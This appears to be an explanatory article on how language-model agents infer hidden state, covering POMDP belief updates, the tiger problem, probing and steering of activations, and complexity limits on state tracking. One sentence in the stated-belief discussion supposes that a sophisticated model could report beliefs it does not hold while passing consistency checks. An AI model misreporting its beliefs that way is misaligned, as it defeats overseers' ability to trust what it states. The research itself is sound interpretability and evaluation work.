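# Hidden state and belief tracking in language-model agents

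## What it means to hold a belief about something unseen

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives an observation, writes text, takes an action through a tool, and gets the result as its next observation. It has nearly always seen only part of the world it acts on. Researchers in hidden state and belief tracking study how well such agents infer the rest, and how their beliefs about it go wrong.

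Suppose an agent is repairing an online shop whose checkout page has stopped working. It has read one log, in which requests to the payment database time out. A crashed database would produce that log, but so would a broken network link to a healthy database. The agent can restart the database or spend time on another check. A restart fixes the problem if the database has crashed, but if the link is broken, it repairs nothing and cuts off every other service that uses the database. The right choice depends on how likely a crash is, which the agent can't determine from the log.

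### States, observations and the POMDP

The *state* is the full condition of the system at a given moment, including whether the database is running, whether the link works, and what each file contains. The *hidden state* is the part the agent cannot observe directly. An *observation* is whatever reaches the agent, such as a log or an error message. An *action* is anything the agent does, and most actions change the state a little and provide some information. The *history* is the full record of past actions and observations.

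The standard mathematical model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence and defined it by six parts:

- S, the set of possible states, and A, the set of actions
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the system ends up in state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s
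- R(s, a), the expected reward for taking action a in state s
- Ω, the set of possible observations
- O(o | s′, a), the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives the observation o but never the state s. The agent aims to maximize its expected reward over time.

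The model fits language-model agents fairly well. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent errors, describes each turn of the loop in the model's terms: the agent plans, acts, perceives part of the resulting state, stores what happened and revises its picture of the world. T accounts for unreliable tools. In the survey's example, a command to turn off the lights works 90% of the time, and otherwise a network delay or system error leaves them on. The survey calls the agent's picture its "belief state", though strictly that term means a probability distribution over the possible states, given the history.

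### Predict, then correct

Write b(s) for the probability that the agent gives to state s. After action a and observation o, the new belief b′ is

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum on the right is the prediction, which accounts for where the action would have moved the system from each state it might have been in. The factor O is the correction, which raises the probability of states that make the observation likely and lowers the probability of the others. Dividing by the total then makes the probabilities add up to 1.

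In the lights example, the agent knows the lights are on and sends the command to turn them off, so the prediction gives 0.9 to "off" and 0.1 to "on". The tool then returns "OK". If it returns "OK" for every command it passes along, whether or not the lamp responds, then O is the same in both states and the correction changes nothing. The agent should still give a 10% probability to the lights being on. A camera image of a dark room, by contrast, would be evidence that they are off.

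Kaelbling and colleagues give an example in which prediction and observation both change the belief. A robot is in a row of four cells, and the third cell is the goal, the only one it can recognise. Each move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way with probability 0.1, and a robot that runs into an end wall stays where it is. At the start, the robot is equally likely to be in cell 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and does not see the goal. The prediction puts a third of the probability on the goal cell, but the observation rules that cell out, and rescaling leaves probabilities of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 for the four cells. After the robot moves east again, still without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74, so the robot is probably in cell 4, even though it has seen only identical blank cells.

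The prediction is easy to forget because the new information seems to come from the observation. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) reports that the first version of its belief-tracking algorithm accidentally left the prediction out, which gives a wrong answer whenever the state can change.

### Why the belief can replace the history

An agent that has computed its belief state correctly can discard its history of actions and observations. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic because the history would add no information about the current state. This follows from the Markov property. Rewards and later observations depend on the past only through the current state, so the past can affect a decision only by changing the probability of each possible current state. If a plan is worth V(s) when it starts in state s, it is worth Σₛ b(s)V(s) to an agent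 with belief b. Two histories that lead to the same b therefore give every plan the same value, and the same plan is best after both.

The tiger problem shows why the whole distribution matters, not just its most likely state. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman introduced it in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1994), and it is still the usual small test case. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the safe door brings +10 and opening the tiger's door brings −100. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Once it opens a door, the game starts again with the tiger behind a random door.

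Before any sound, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.5. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves the belief alone and only the correction matters. One sound from the left gives

0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

and a second sound from the left gives

0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97

If the second sound comes from the right instead, it cancels the first and the belief returns to 0.5. Each sound multiplies the odds for the side it comes from by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7.

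| Sounds heard | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected value of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | −45 |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| left, right | 0.50 | −45 |
| left, left | about 0.97 | about +6.7 |
| left, right, left, left | about 0.97 | about +6.7 |

At a belief of 0.85, the agent is probably right about where the tiger is but should still not open a door. Opening one has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, while listening has a reward of −1. At 0.97, the expected reward of opening the door rises to about +6.7. The most likely state is the same in both cases, but the chance of being wrong falls from 0.15 to 0.03. With a single decision left, opening a door is better than listening once the belief passes 0.90.

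Kaelbling and colleagues computed the best policy for the repeated game, in which later rewards count for somewhat less. The agent listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then opens the opposite door. It has to remember just the difference between the two counts, however long the history becomes. If listening is only 65% accurate, the required difference rises from two to five.

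### An agent that keeps text instead of probabilities

A standard language-model agent carries text, rather than b, from one step to the next. Chattopadhayay and Halder describe how a program writes the history out as a string, the model samples a continuation, and a parser extracts the action from it. Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026) add in *PABU* that the agent isn't given T or O either, since the dynamics of the environment are unknown in most real tasks. (They too use "belief state" differently, to mean a short written summary that they say is not a probability estimate.) Any belief that such an agent has is implicit, and the model has to recover it from the text at every call.

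In principle this loses no information, because the record contains the history and the history determines the belief. But the model responds to the record's wording as well as to what the record implies. "Left, left" and "left, right, left, left" lead to the same belief, but they are different prompts, and nothing in the design guarantees the same action after both. This does not show that any particular model gets the tiger problem wrong, and a capable model can count the sounds or write out Bayes' rule in its reasoning before it acts.

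Chattopadhayay and Halder did find a model that got it wrong. They ran 40 episodes of the tiger problem with GPT-4o, now an old model. When the prompt held only the latest sound, the model always opened a door immediately, which is the bet listed at −6.5 in the table. It chose correctly in 32 episodes and met the tiger in 8, for an average score of −12. Asking it to maintain a belief in words changed nothing. When software computed the probabilities for it, the model listened more and succeeded in 38 episodes. They did not test an agent that sees its full record, as most agents do, so the result is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. It does show that a prompt can include a written "belief" that has no effect on what the model does.

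### Stated, decoded and inferred beliefs

If the belief is implicit, researchers have to measure it indirectly, commonly in one of three ways. A *stated belief* is the claim or probability the model gives when asked or when explaining itself. A *decoded belief* is what a researcher can read about the hidden state from the model's activations, the vectors of numbers the network computes as it processes text. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the hidden fact from those vectors. A *belief inferred from behaviour* is the probability that would make sense of the agent's choices.

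Terminology varies between papers. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes "probing" the beliefs of household agents, but it does this by appending questions to the agent's history and reading the replies, so it measures stated beliefs.

Beliefs are hard to infer from behaviour because a choice reflects preferences as well as beliefs. An agent that opens a door after one sound may be overconfident, or it may have only a weak preference for avoiding the tiger. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. An agent that asks a patient no further questions may be too sure of its diagnosis, or it may think more questions would burden the patient.

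Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, get around this by collecting many answers about the same unknown. For each case they put 16 separate prompts to a model. Some asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision, with the stakes set out as a threshold, as the costs of two kinds of error, or as a bet. The cases came from kidney-disease screening, from the hidden-role game Werewolf and from forecasts of social-science experiments. They then fitted a single number z per case, the supposed belief, and required the chance of each decision to rise with it:

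logit Pr(action) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

where logit(z) is the logarithm of the odds z/(1 − z). If the model has no coherent belief, one number should predict its other answers badly. For the most capable models it predicted them well, ranking cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. For weaker models it did much worse. Those models also shifted with the framing, and often wanted a higher probability before acting when the same decision came as a bet.

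Asking the model directly for a probability worked fairly well as a shortcut. In the best models, that one answer had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn what an agent believes by asking it, but the result comes from one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions, not long tasks in which the state keeps changing.

Yamin and colleagues found the remaining gap with a stricter test. If a stated probability captures all the model's information about a patient, then the model's diagnosis should not help predict the true condition once the probability is known. The diagnosis did help in all 16 combinations of model and medical dataset, so it reflected information missing from the models' stated beliefs. The stronger models left out only a small amount. Adding the diagnosis cut the error in predicting the true condition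 by about 5 to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

Even a perfect score on this test would not have shown that a model holds the belief it reports, because a model that reports random numbers and acts at random also passes. Yamin and colleagues therefore also check that actions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. A model that passes both checks behaves like some roughly rational agent that holds the belief it reports, though a sufficiently sophisticated liar could behave the same way.

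Decoded beliefs can also differ from stated ones. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared the two in games with hidden cards, roles and strategies, using three open models. In four of five comparisons, the belief decoded by the probe was closer to the truth than the model's answer. The researchers trained the probe on the true answers, so it finds the most accurate information it can extract from the activations. The model may not use that information, so the result does not establish that the model held a more accurate belief than it stated.

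The three can disagree for several ordinary reasons, none of which requires deceit. A question about the state is a new prompt, and the model may answer it with a different computation from the one that chose the action. Sampled reasoning also makes answers vary. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times before giving a probability, about half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from which reasoning the model happened to write. Training can also distort how a model words its confidence without changing what it does. A model may also act on a belief in some situations and not in others. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models trained on false facts sometimes acted on them in one scenario and ignored them in the next. Even a correct belief may not affect the action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues,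 2026) describes a model that correctly reported a wall in its way and walked into it.

### Where hidden state comes from

Often a fact is hidden only because the agent has not looked. For example, an object may be in a room the agent has not entered, or a setting may be in a file it has not opened. One look would reveal the fact, and the difficulty is choosing where to look and remembering what was there.

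The shop's database, the tiger and the patient's illness are harder because the agent sees only their effects, and different causes can produce the same effect. Here O is noisy, so a single observation rarely identifies the cause, and the agent has to weigh several against each other.

An agent may also have to infer what other people know from how they act. In the poker game that Sobotka and colleagues used, each of three players sees one card from a deck of twenty and has to judge the others' cards from their bets. A bet depends on the player's card, what the player thinks the others believe, and whether the player is bluffing. To estimate how likely a bet is given a particular card, an agent needs some model of how the other player thinks.

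The tiger stays put while the agent listens, but databases and shared files can change while the agent is not looking. A colleague may restart the payment database while the agent is reading about network faults. In principle, the prediction step accounts for this by making the belief less certain over time when the state can change by itself, even if no new observation arrives. A text record does not adjust in this way, so the log line about the timeouts is still in the agent's context, word for word, an hour after the database has come back.

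## What a model's internal activations reveal about hidden state

The agent's record is only text, so any updating of beliefs has to happen either in the reasoning the model writes or inside the network as it reads. Anyone with the model's weights can record every activation and look for updating inside the network, but it is hard to decide which activations amount to a belief.

### Why predicting text can require a belief

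Developers train language models mainly to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. That training includes no labels for the hidden causes behind the text, but a model may still have to track them. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why with a simple process that writes a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats.

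An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" can work out that a random digit comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after "10", because the observer cannot tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 is due. If the next digit is 0 in both cases, the digit after that must be 0 following "010" and 1 following "100". An observer who had kept only the forecast of equal chances could not tell these cases apart. To predict later digits well, the observer has to keep a belief about where the process is in its cycle.

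A recurrent network carries a summary from one token to the next, and it is a theorem that the network can make the best possible predictions only if this summary holds all the information from earlier tokens that helps predict later ones. The argument is weaker for a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, because it can look back at earlier tokens at every step. For transformers, Shai and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis to test.

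### The Mess3 experiment

Their main test used a hidden Markov model, which is a POMDP without actions or rewards. The model, called Mess3, has three hidden states and produces the tokens A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then produces a token, which matches the new state 85% of the time. The correct belief follows the same predict-and-correct rule as before. Starting from equal probabilities, the tokens A, A raise the probability of the first state to 0.97. If the next token is B, that probability falls to 0.54. It would be 0.91 after the same three tokens if the state could never change, so much of the drop comes from the prediction step.

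Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. Each token applies one of three fixed rules that move every point, so the set of reachable beliefs is a fractal, built from distorted copies of itself at ever smaller scales. An accidental match to such an intricate shape is unlikely.

The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 sequences, without showing it the states. For each input, they recorded the 64 activations in its final layer, *a*, and calculated the correct belief, *b*. They fitted the linear map b ≈ Wa + c, and the mapped activations formed the fractal. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed into the middle of the triangle.

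Each belief in Mess3 gives a different next-token forecast, so a network that computed only forecasts would also show the fractal. The study's second process avoids this problem by generating two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. This produces 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same forecast. Distances between the beliefs decoded from the network closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). The map worked only on activations from all the layers together.

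This is good evidence that the network represents more than the next token. The researchers did not test whether it uses the decoded beliefs to make its predictions.

### How attention builds the geometry

A Bayesian observer works through tokens one at a time, since each update starts from the last belief, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. Its *attention* mechanism gives each position a weighted sum of vectors from that position and earlier ones, and the weights cannot be negative. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 processes approximates the Bayesian update. Attention computes roughly

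Pr(S_d) + Σₛ [Pr(S_d | zₛ) − Pr(S_d)]

where S_d is the hidden state at the current position d and zₛ is the token at position s. Each token adds its own correction to the starting belief, as if it were the only token in the sequence. The correction shrinks with distance because the state may have changed since. In Mess3 it shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x per step, where x is the chance of moving to each particular other state. With x = 0.15, a token keeps 55% of its influence after one step and about 30% after two. The measured attention weights followed this curve closely and hardly depended on what the tokens were.

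Adding up separate corrections is not the same as applying Bayes' rule, and the activations just after attention did form a different fractal from the correct one. The next component, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately, then transforms that fractal into approximately the correct one.

When x is above 1/3, the factor is negative, so the theory also predicts that a token's influence should switch sign at every step. One set of non-negative attention weights cannot produce this pattern, and transformers with a single attention head did worse on such processes. Transformers with two heads recovered the predicted pattern, with one head supplying the positive parts and the other the negative. These results are for one-layer networks, and the formula fitted less well when tokens were highly informative about the state.

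### From toy processes to pretrained models

Ordinary text has many hidden causes at once, and a belief over all their combinations quickly becomes too large to store. Five causes with three possible values each have 243 combinations, so the full belief takes 242 numbers, while a separate belief about each cause takes only 10 in total. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a token stream that merged five processes of this size, and 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the activations. Early in training, the networks represented the beliefs separately even when added noise made the causes dependent on each other and separate beliefs therefore less accurate. With more noise, they later added dimensions.

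If large models do the same, it could matter for agents. In the online shop, either a broken link or a crashed database would explain the timeouts, so ruling out the broken link should make a crashed database more likely. An agent with fully separate beliefs about the two would not make that update.

Jerpelea (2026) moved the test closer to real language in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while a program nudged its activations in one of eight directions. The active direction was the hidden state, which lasted about 20 tokens on average before moving to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone and decoded the state correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with access to the writing model. The fit to the ideal observer's probabilities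 was R² = 0.49.

Little of that score depends on the ring. A second transformer, trained on text in which the same eight directions followed one another in random order, had no ring to learn but still reached R² = 0.41 on the original documents. Both networks had learned to recognise the eight directions from the words. The first scored 0.08 higher, and only that difference suggests that it had also learned how the state moves. Before the first switch in each document, where knowing the ring doesn't help, the two networks' scores were indistinguishable.

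For models pretrained on real text, the evidence is thinner. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's forecasts matched the curve, and its activations lay along smooth, bent surfaces, where position varied with the curve's mean and spread. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the forecast moved to the new mean quickly. The forecast's spread widened at first and took about 300 tokens to settle, much as one would expect of an observer unsure what had changed. These results are evidence that the model keeps a running estimate of the mean and spread, but not that it represents a full probability distribution over their possible values.

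In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for belief triangles without knowing in advance what they would be about, and found 13 candidate groups of features. In five of them, the position within the triangle (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed that test. Only one of the five, apparently about grammatical person, also did well when Levinson pushed the activations towards a corner and checked the resulting text. It scored 0.42, but a random group reached 0.36. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

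### What a probe can and cannot show

The linear maps above are all probes. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many situations where the hidden fact is known, records the activations at a chosen point, and uses some of the cases to fit a map from the activations to the fact. The model stays fixed. If the probe is accurate on the remaining cases, the activations contain the information in a form simple enough to extract.

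Decoding information from activations with a probe does not show that the model uses it. Researchers commonly test this by steering, which means pushing the activations in the probe's direction and seeing whether behaviour changes to match. A weak response is hard to interpret, because the model may ignore the belief or the push may have produced activations that don't correspond to any sensible belief. When Sarfati and colleagues pushed activations in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 towards those for 700, the forecast at the halfway point was far too spread out. Following the curved surface on which the activations lie largely avoided this.

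A probe can infer a belief that the model never formed. If the activations stored only an opponent's past moves, for example, a probe could learn to count them and derive a belief from the counts. Researchers limit this risk by keeping the probe simple. They can also train the same kind of probe on the raw observations to measure how accurate it is without the model.

A model may also represent a fact that a probe fails to decode. In the three-bit process above, a probe on any single layer would have missed beliefs that were spread across several layers.

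### Hidden strategies, cards and words

Sobotka and colleagues' study of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B is the most detailed application of these methods to language models acting under uncertainty. In its repeated matrix games, two players choose A or B simultaneously and receive points from a table. The model has to infer the fixed probability that its opponent plays A. In generalised Kuhn poker, the model can't see the other players' cards. In The Chameleon, all players but one know a secret word. Each player says one word related to it, and then they vote on who doesn't know it.

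The prompts asked only for an action. Sobotka and colleagues fitted linear probes to activations from a middle or late layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The four comparisons mentioned earlier, in which the decoded belief was more accurate than the stated one, covered the opponent's strategy, the game's equilibrium (the mix of moves where neither player gains by switching), the opponent's card and who the chameleon was.

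The fifth, on the secret word, had the opposite result, but the researchers could not train an ordinary probe for it. They instead compared the activations with the model's own vectors for the candidate words, which is a cruder method, so this exception is weak evidence about where the better belief was.

Linear predictors trained on the moves, payoffs and other information in the prompt provide a check on whether the probes were doing the inference. With Llama, these predictors nearly matched the probe on the opponent's strategy, as expected, since counting moves gives a good estimate of it. They stayed at chance on the equilibrium and on which of two types the opponent belonged to, while the probe did clearly better, so the model must have done some of the inference for those two.

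The models inferred an opponent's type less reliably when doing so took more steps. In the easiest condition, the prompt gave each type's probability of playing A, and the model had to match the opponent's moves to one of them. Probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When each type had different probabilities in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. In the third condition, the model first had to derive each type's strategy from a payoff table, and accuracy stayed low or dropped further, sometimes almost to chance. A more flexible, nonlinear probe showed the same decline, so the simplicity of the probe doesn't fully explain it. However, the three tasks differ in more than the number of steps. The result is also separate from the limits on following a long series of changes, which the next section covers.

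Llama did not always play better when the opponent's type was easier to decode. In a version where every prompt included the payoffs, it chose the best action most often in the third condition (94% of the time), where the type was hardest to decode. It may have chosen its actions directly from the past moves and the payoffs, without working out the type.

By round 15, the researchers could decode the opponent's first and latest moves most easily from Llama's activations, and the moves in the middle least easily. If the opponent has a fixed strategy, a correct belief depends only on how many times it made each move, not on their order. Moves that are easier to decode don't necessarily have more influence on the model's choice, but an opponent might be able to exploit a model that gives extra weight to the first and most recent moves.

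### Agreement with Bayes' rule over time

A belief can be roughly accurate and still respond badly to new evidence. To measure the response, Sobotka and colleagues compare each change in the belief with the change that Bayes' rule requires. For two possible hidden facts z and z′, the observed change at round t is

Δ̂ₜ = log[b̂ₜ(z) / b̂ₜ(z′)] − log[b̂ₜ₋₁(z) / b̂ₜ₋₁(z′)]

and the required change is

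Λₜ = log[P(oₜ | z, hₜ₋₁) / P(oₜ | z′, hₜ₋₁)]

where b̂ₜ is the decoded or stated belief, oₜ the new observation and hₜ₋₁ the earlier history. If one type plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%, seeing an A should multiply the odds of the first type by 0.28/0.63, or about 0.44, in any round. The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between Δ̂ₜ and Λₜ across many games. A value of 1 means that the changes are perfectly proportional to the required ones. Correlation ignores their overall size, so the researchers also report the slope of the fitted line, which falls below 1 when the model reacts too little.

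The coefficient for decoded beliefs started well above the one for stated beliefs, but by round 10 of the matrix games it had fallen to less than half its initial value. In poker and The Chameleon, it fell that far in only three turns. Llama's slope in the matrix games started near 1 and then dropped, so its beliefs still moved in the right direction but by too little.

Some of this decline may come from the probe. As evidence accumulates, the correct log-odds keep growing, while the output of a regularised linear probe tends to level off. But the coefficient for stated beliefs, which involve no probe, also fell. In poker and The Chameleon, the standard is also looser because P(oₜ | z, hₜ₋₁) comes from a language model's probabilities for each bet or word. The coefficient there measures consistency with that model's predictions about the other players, which may be wrong. The later discussion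 of weighing uncertain evidence covers tests of stated beliefs on problems with known likelihoods.

### What the models could have earned

Given a belief b̂ about the opponent's next move a′, the best response is the action a with the highest expected payoff, Σ b̂(a′)u(a, a′), where u is the number of points. Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best response to the decoded belief in 1,000 matrix games. In about 95% of them, it would have scored more points than the model's own mix of actions. For Llama, it would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement, while Llama's actual play was only about a third of the way from random play to the best possible play.

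The models clearly played worse than the available information allowed, but this doesn't show that they knew what the opponent would do and ignored it. The belief in question is the opponent's strategy, the one target that a linear predictor could estimate nearly as well from the raw prompt as from the activations, so decoding it is weak evidence that the models had worked it out. Also, in about half of such randomly drawn games, one action is better whatever the opponent does. In a sample game from the study, B yields 9.6 or 7.9 and A yields 4.2 or 4.4, so a player needs no belief about the opponent to choose B. When a model chose the worse action in a game like this, the failure can't have been about beliefs.

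Llama's choices partly reflected a preference for the letter A. It often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when that response was labeled A, but a much lower probability when it was labeled B. Llama still preferred A after the researchers swapped the labels. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias but did not reliably raise payoffs across the three kinds of game.

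Steering experiments gave mixed evidence that the decoded beliefs affect actions. In the matrix games, pushing the activations towards a different opponent strategy shifted the model's play the expected way in around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In poker, gpt-oss stayed near chance, and so did the models in The Chameleon, where the researchers could steer only with cruder word vectors. The decoded direction has some influence, at least in the simplest game. The weak results elsewhere could mean that the models make little use of the belief, or that pushing activations along a single direction is a poor way to change it.

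### Stronger models and written reasoning

These three models are mid-sized and open-weight, and unlike most current agents, they had to choose without writing any reasoning first. An appendix covers GPT-5.4 mini, which answered directly, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing first. Their developers do not release activations, so the comparison is limited to stated beliefs and actions.

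Reasoning helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a great deal, and they stated more accurate beliefs in almost every game. They did better with red and blue rounds than without them, probably because they could work through the extra evidence explicitly. The preference for particular letters mostly disappeared. Agreement with Bayes' rule still fell over the rounds, but more slowly.

Even without reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini nearly closed the payoff gap in the two-action games, where the best response to its own stated belief would have earned a higher payoff in only 8.5% of cases. The 95% figure therefore should not be applied to frontier models, although part of the problem returned when the games had a third action, with the share rising to 28.1%.

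This evidence doesn't settle whether a reasoning model's activations encode more accurate beliefs than the ones it writes down. Once a model has written "the opponent plays A about 60% of the time", that sentence is part of its input, so a probe applied afterwards may only recover the written estimate. A fair comparison would need activations from before the sentence, which only the developers can collect for closed models.

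## Following a state through a sequence of changes

Belief tracking is simplest when there is no noise. The agent knows the initial state, reads an accurate description of every change, and has to work out the current state. Researchers call this task *state tracking*. In the update formula, T is always 0 or 1 in this case, so the belief puts all its probability on one state. Only the prediction step is needed, because the correction would change nothing. The current state still counts as hidden because the agent's record does not contain it.

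Suppose five people are in five rooms, and some of them swap.

| Change | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ann and Ben swap rooms | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben and Cal swap rooms | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Ann and Cal swap rooms | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben and Dee swap rooms | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The agent gets the starting rooms and the list of swaps, and has to produce the last row. From the latest line about Cal, the agent can learn that Cal took Ann's room, but it needs an earlier line to work out which room that was. The order of the swaps also matters. If the first two had happened in the opposite order, they would have left Ann, Ben and Cal in rooms 3, 1 and 2 instead of 2, 3 and 1.

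An agent that misses the first swap and reads the rest correctly ends up with Ann in room 2 and Cal in room 1. Reading more swaps correctly will never fix this error. Every swap is reversible, so two different arrangements that go through the same swaps stay different.

### Why a fixed number of layers can be too few

A transformer works on all positions in parallel, so its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can compute when each needs the result of the one before. But the list of swaps can grow without limit.

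Complexity theory makes this precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a reasonable number of gates, each of which can check whether enough of its inputs are 1. Circuits for the class NC¹ use gates with only two inputs, but their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that fixed-depth transformers lie within TC⁰, assuming that the precision of their arithmetic grows only logarithmically with the input. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations of five items, which is what the room swaps require, is complete for NC¹, meaning that every problem in NC¹ can be rewritten as one of this kind. If such a transformer could compose these permutations for sequences of every length, all of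 NC¹ would therefore lie within TC⁰. Complexity theorists conjecture that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

The result requires at least five items. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) explain in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that with three items, a fixed-depth circuit can find the answer by keeping two counts, one modulo 2 and the other modulo 3. Permutations of four items also break down into stages of counting, but permutations of five don't.

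The argument rules out a transformer that answers correctly in one pass for sequences of every length. It does not give a length at which any actual model fails. A network has to preserve the order of the swaps, but it doesn't have to combine them one at a time from left to right. It can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, which takes only ten rounds for 1,000 swaps.

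Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, used this idea to construct transformers that handle n changes with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers. They estimate that 32 layers are enough for 107 changes and 80 layers for about 440,000, but these figures ignore the formula's rounding up, which lowers the limits to 64 and 262,144. They also trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on an equally hard set of permutations of five items. Doubling the length a model could handle took about 4.8 more layers. Width helped much less. Doubling the width of a six-layer model let it handle only about seven more changes.

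A model trained only on permutations can use all its layers for that task, but a general language model has to learn a method from ordinary text and may fail on sequences much shorter than its number of layers would allow.

### Two methods that trained models learn

Li and colleagues studied which method transformers actually learn. They trained small language models, mostly with 160 million parameters, on a million sequences of 100 permutations, training them to give the current arrangement after each permutation. They then fitted probes to every layer and used *activation patching*, which involves running a model on two inputs that differ in one place, copying some activations from one run into the other, and checking whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the later layers were not relying on those activations.

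All the models ended up with one of two patterns. The first matches the pairwise method, which Li and colleagues call the *associative algorithm*. Each layer doubles the number of consecutive changes that a position has combined, from one to two to four. They call the second pattern the *parity-associative algorithm*. Early layers compute whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which requires only counting. This leaves 60 of the 120 possible arrangements, and later layers find the right one by combining stretches of changes, as in the first pattern. They found no sign of a model applying the changes one at a time.

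Both kinds of model were accurate up to roughly the length of their training sequences and then got worse abruptly. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. The others could still tell whether the arrangement was odd or even for a while after they had started to get the arrangement itself wrong. Which method a model learned depended partly on its architecture and initial weights, and sometimes just on the order of the training data. The evidence is indirect, because a different method could produce the same probing and patching results.

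### Language models that wait for the question

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied pretrained models on a task they had not been trained to do. The texts describe which objects are in seven boxes and how objects are then added, removed and moved, and they stop just before naming the contents of one box.

At that last word, probes on CodeLlama-13B correctly classified whether an object was in the box in question about 90% of the time (chance is 50%). Probes trained to predict which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the time (chance is about 12%). The model evidently collected the facts about one box once the question made clear which one mattered, rather than keeping track of all the boxes as it read. That box's earlier contents were no easier to decode in earlier layers, so the layers did not work through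 its history in order.

This way of answering leads to mistakes. When a text describes an object being removed from a box, the model marks the object as removed without tying the mark to that box. The mark makes the model less likely to list the object in any box. This causes no errors in the standard test, because each object is in only one place. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would cause errors if a text included an instruction to remove a hat from Box 0 when the hat was in Box 3. In such cases, CodeLlama-13B omitted the hat from the contents of Box 3 84% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so 49% of the time. When an object was removed from one box and put into another as two separate operations, the smaller model failed to list it 62% of the time and the larger one only 1%. Erasing the mark from the activations corrected many of these errors, which is good evidence that the mark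 causes them.

These models are older and answered without any reasoning, and people also make mistakes on this task. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) compared people and models on natural stories, and accuracy fell for both as the situation became more complicated.

### Why written reasoning removes the limit

A model runs its whole network again for every token it writes. If it writes "Ann 2, Ben 3, Cal 1" after the second swap, the next runs can start from that line and apply just one more swap. The chain of dependent steps therefore grows with the text, but the text has to be long enough. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer stays inside TC⁰ if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They had shown earlier that a number of steps proportional to the input's length is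 enough for any task with a fixed, finite set of states.

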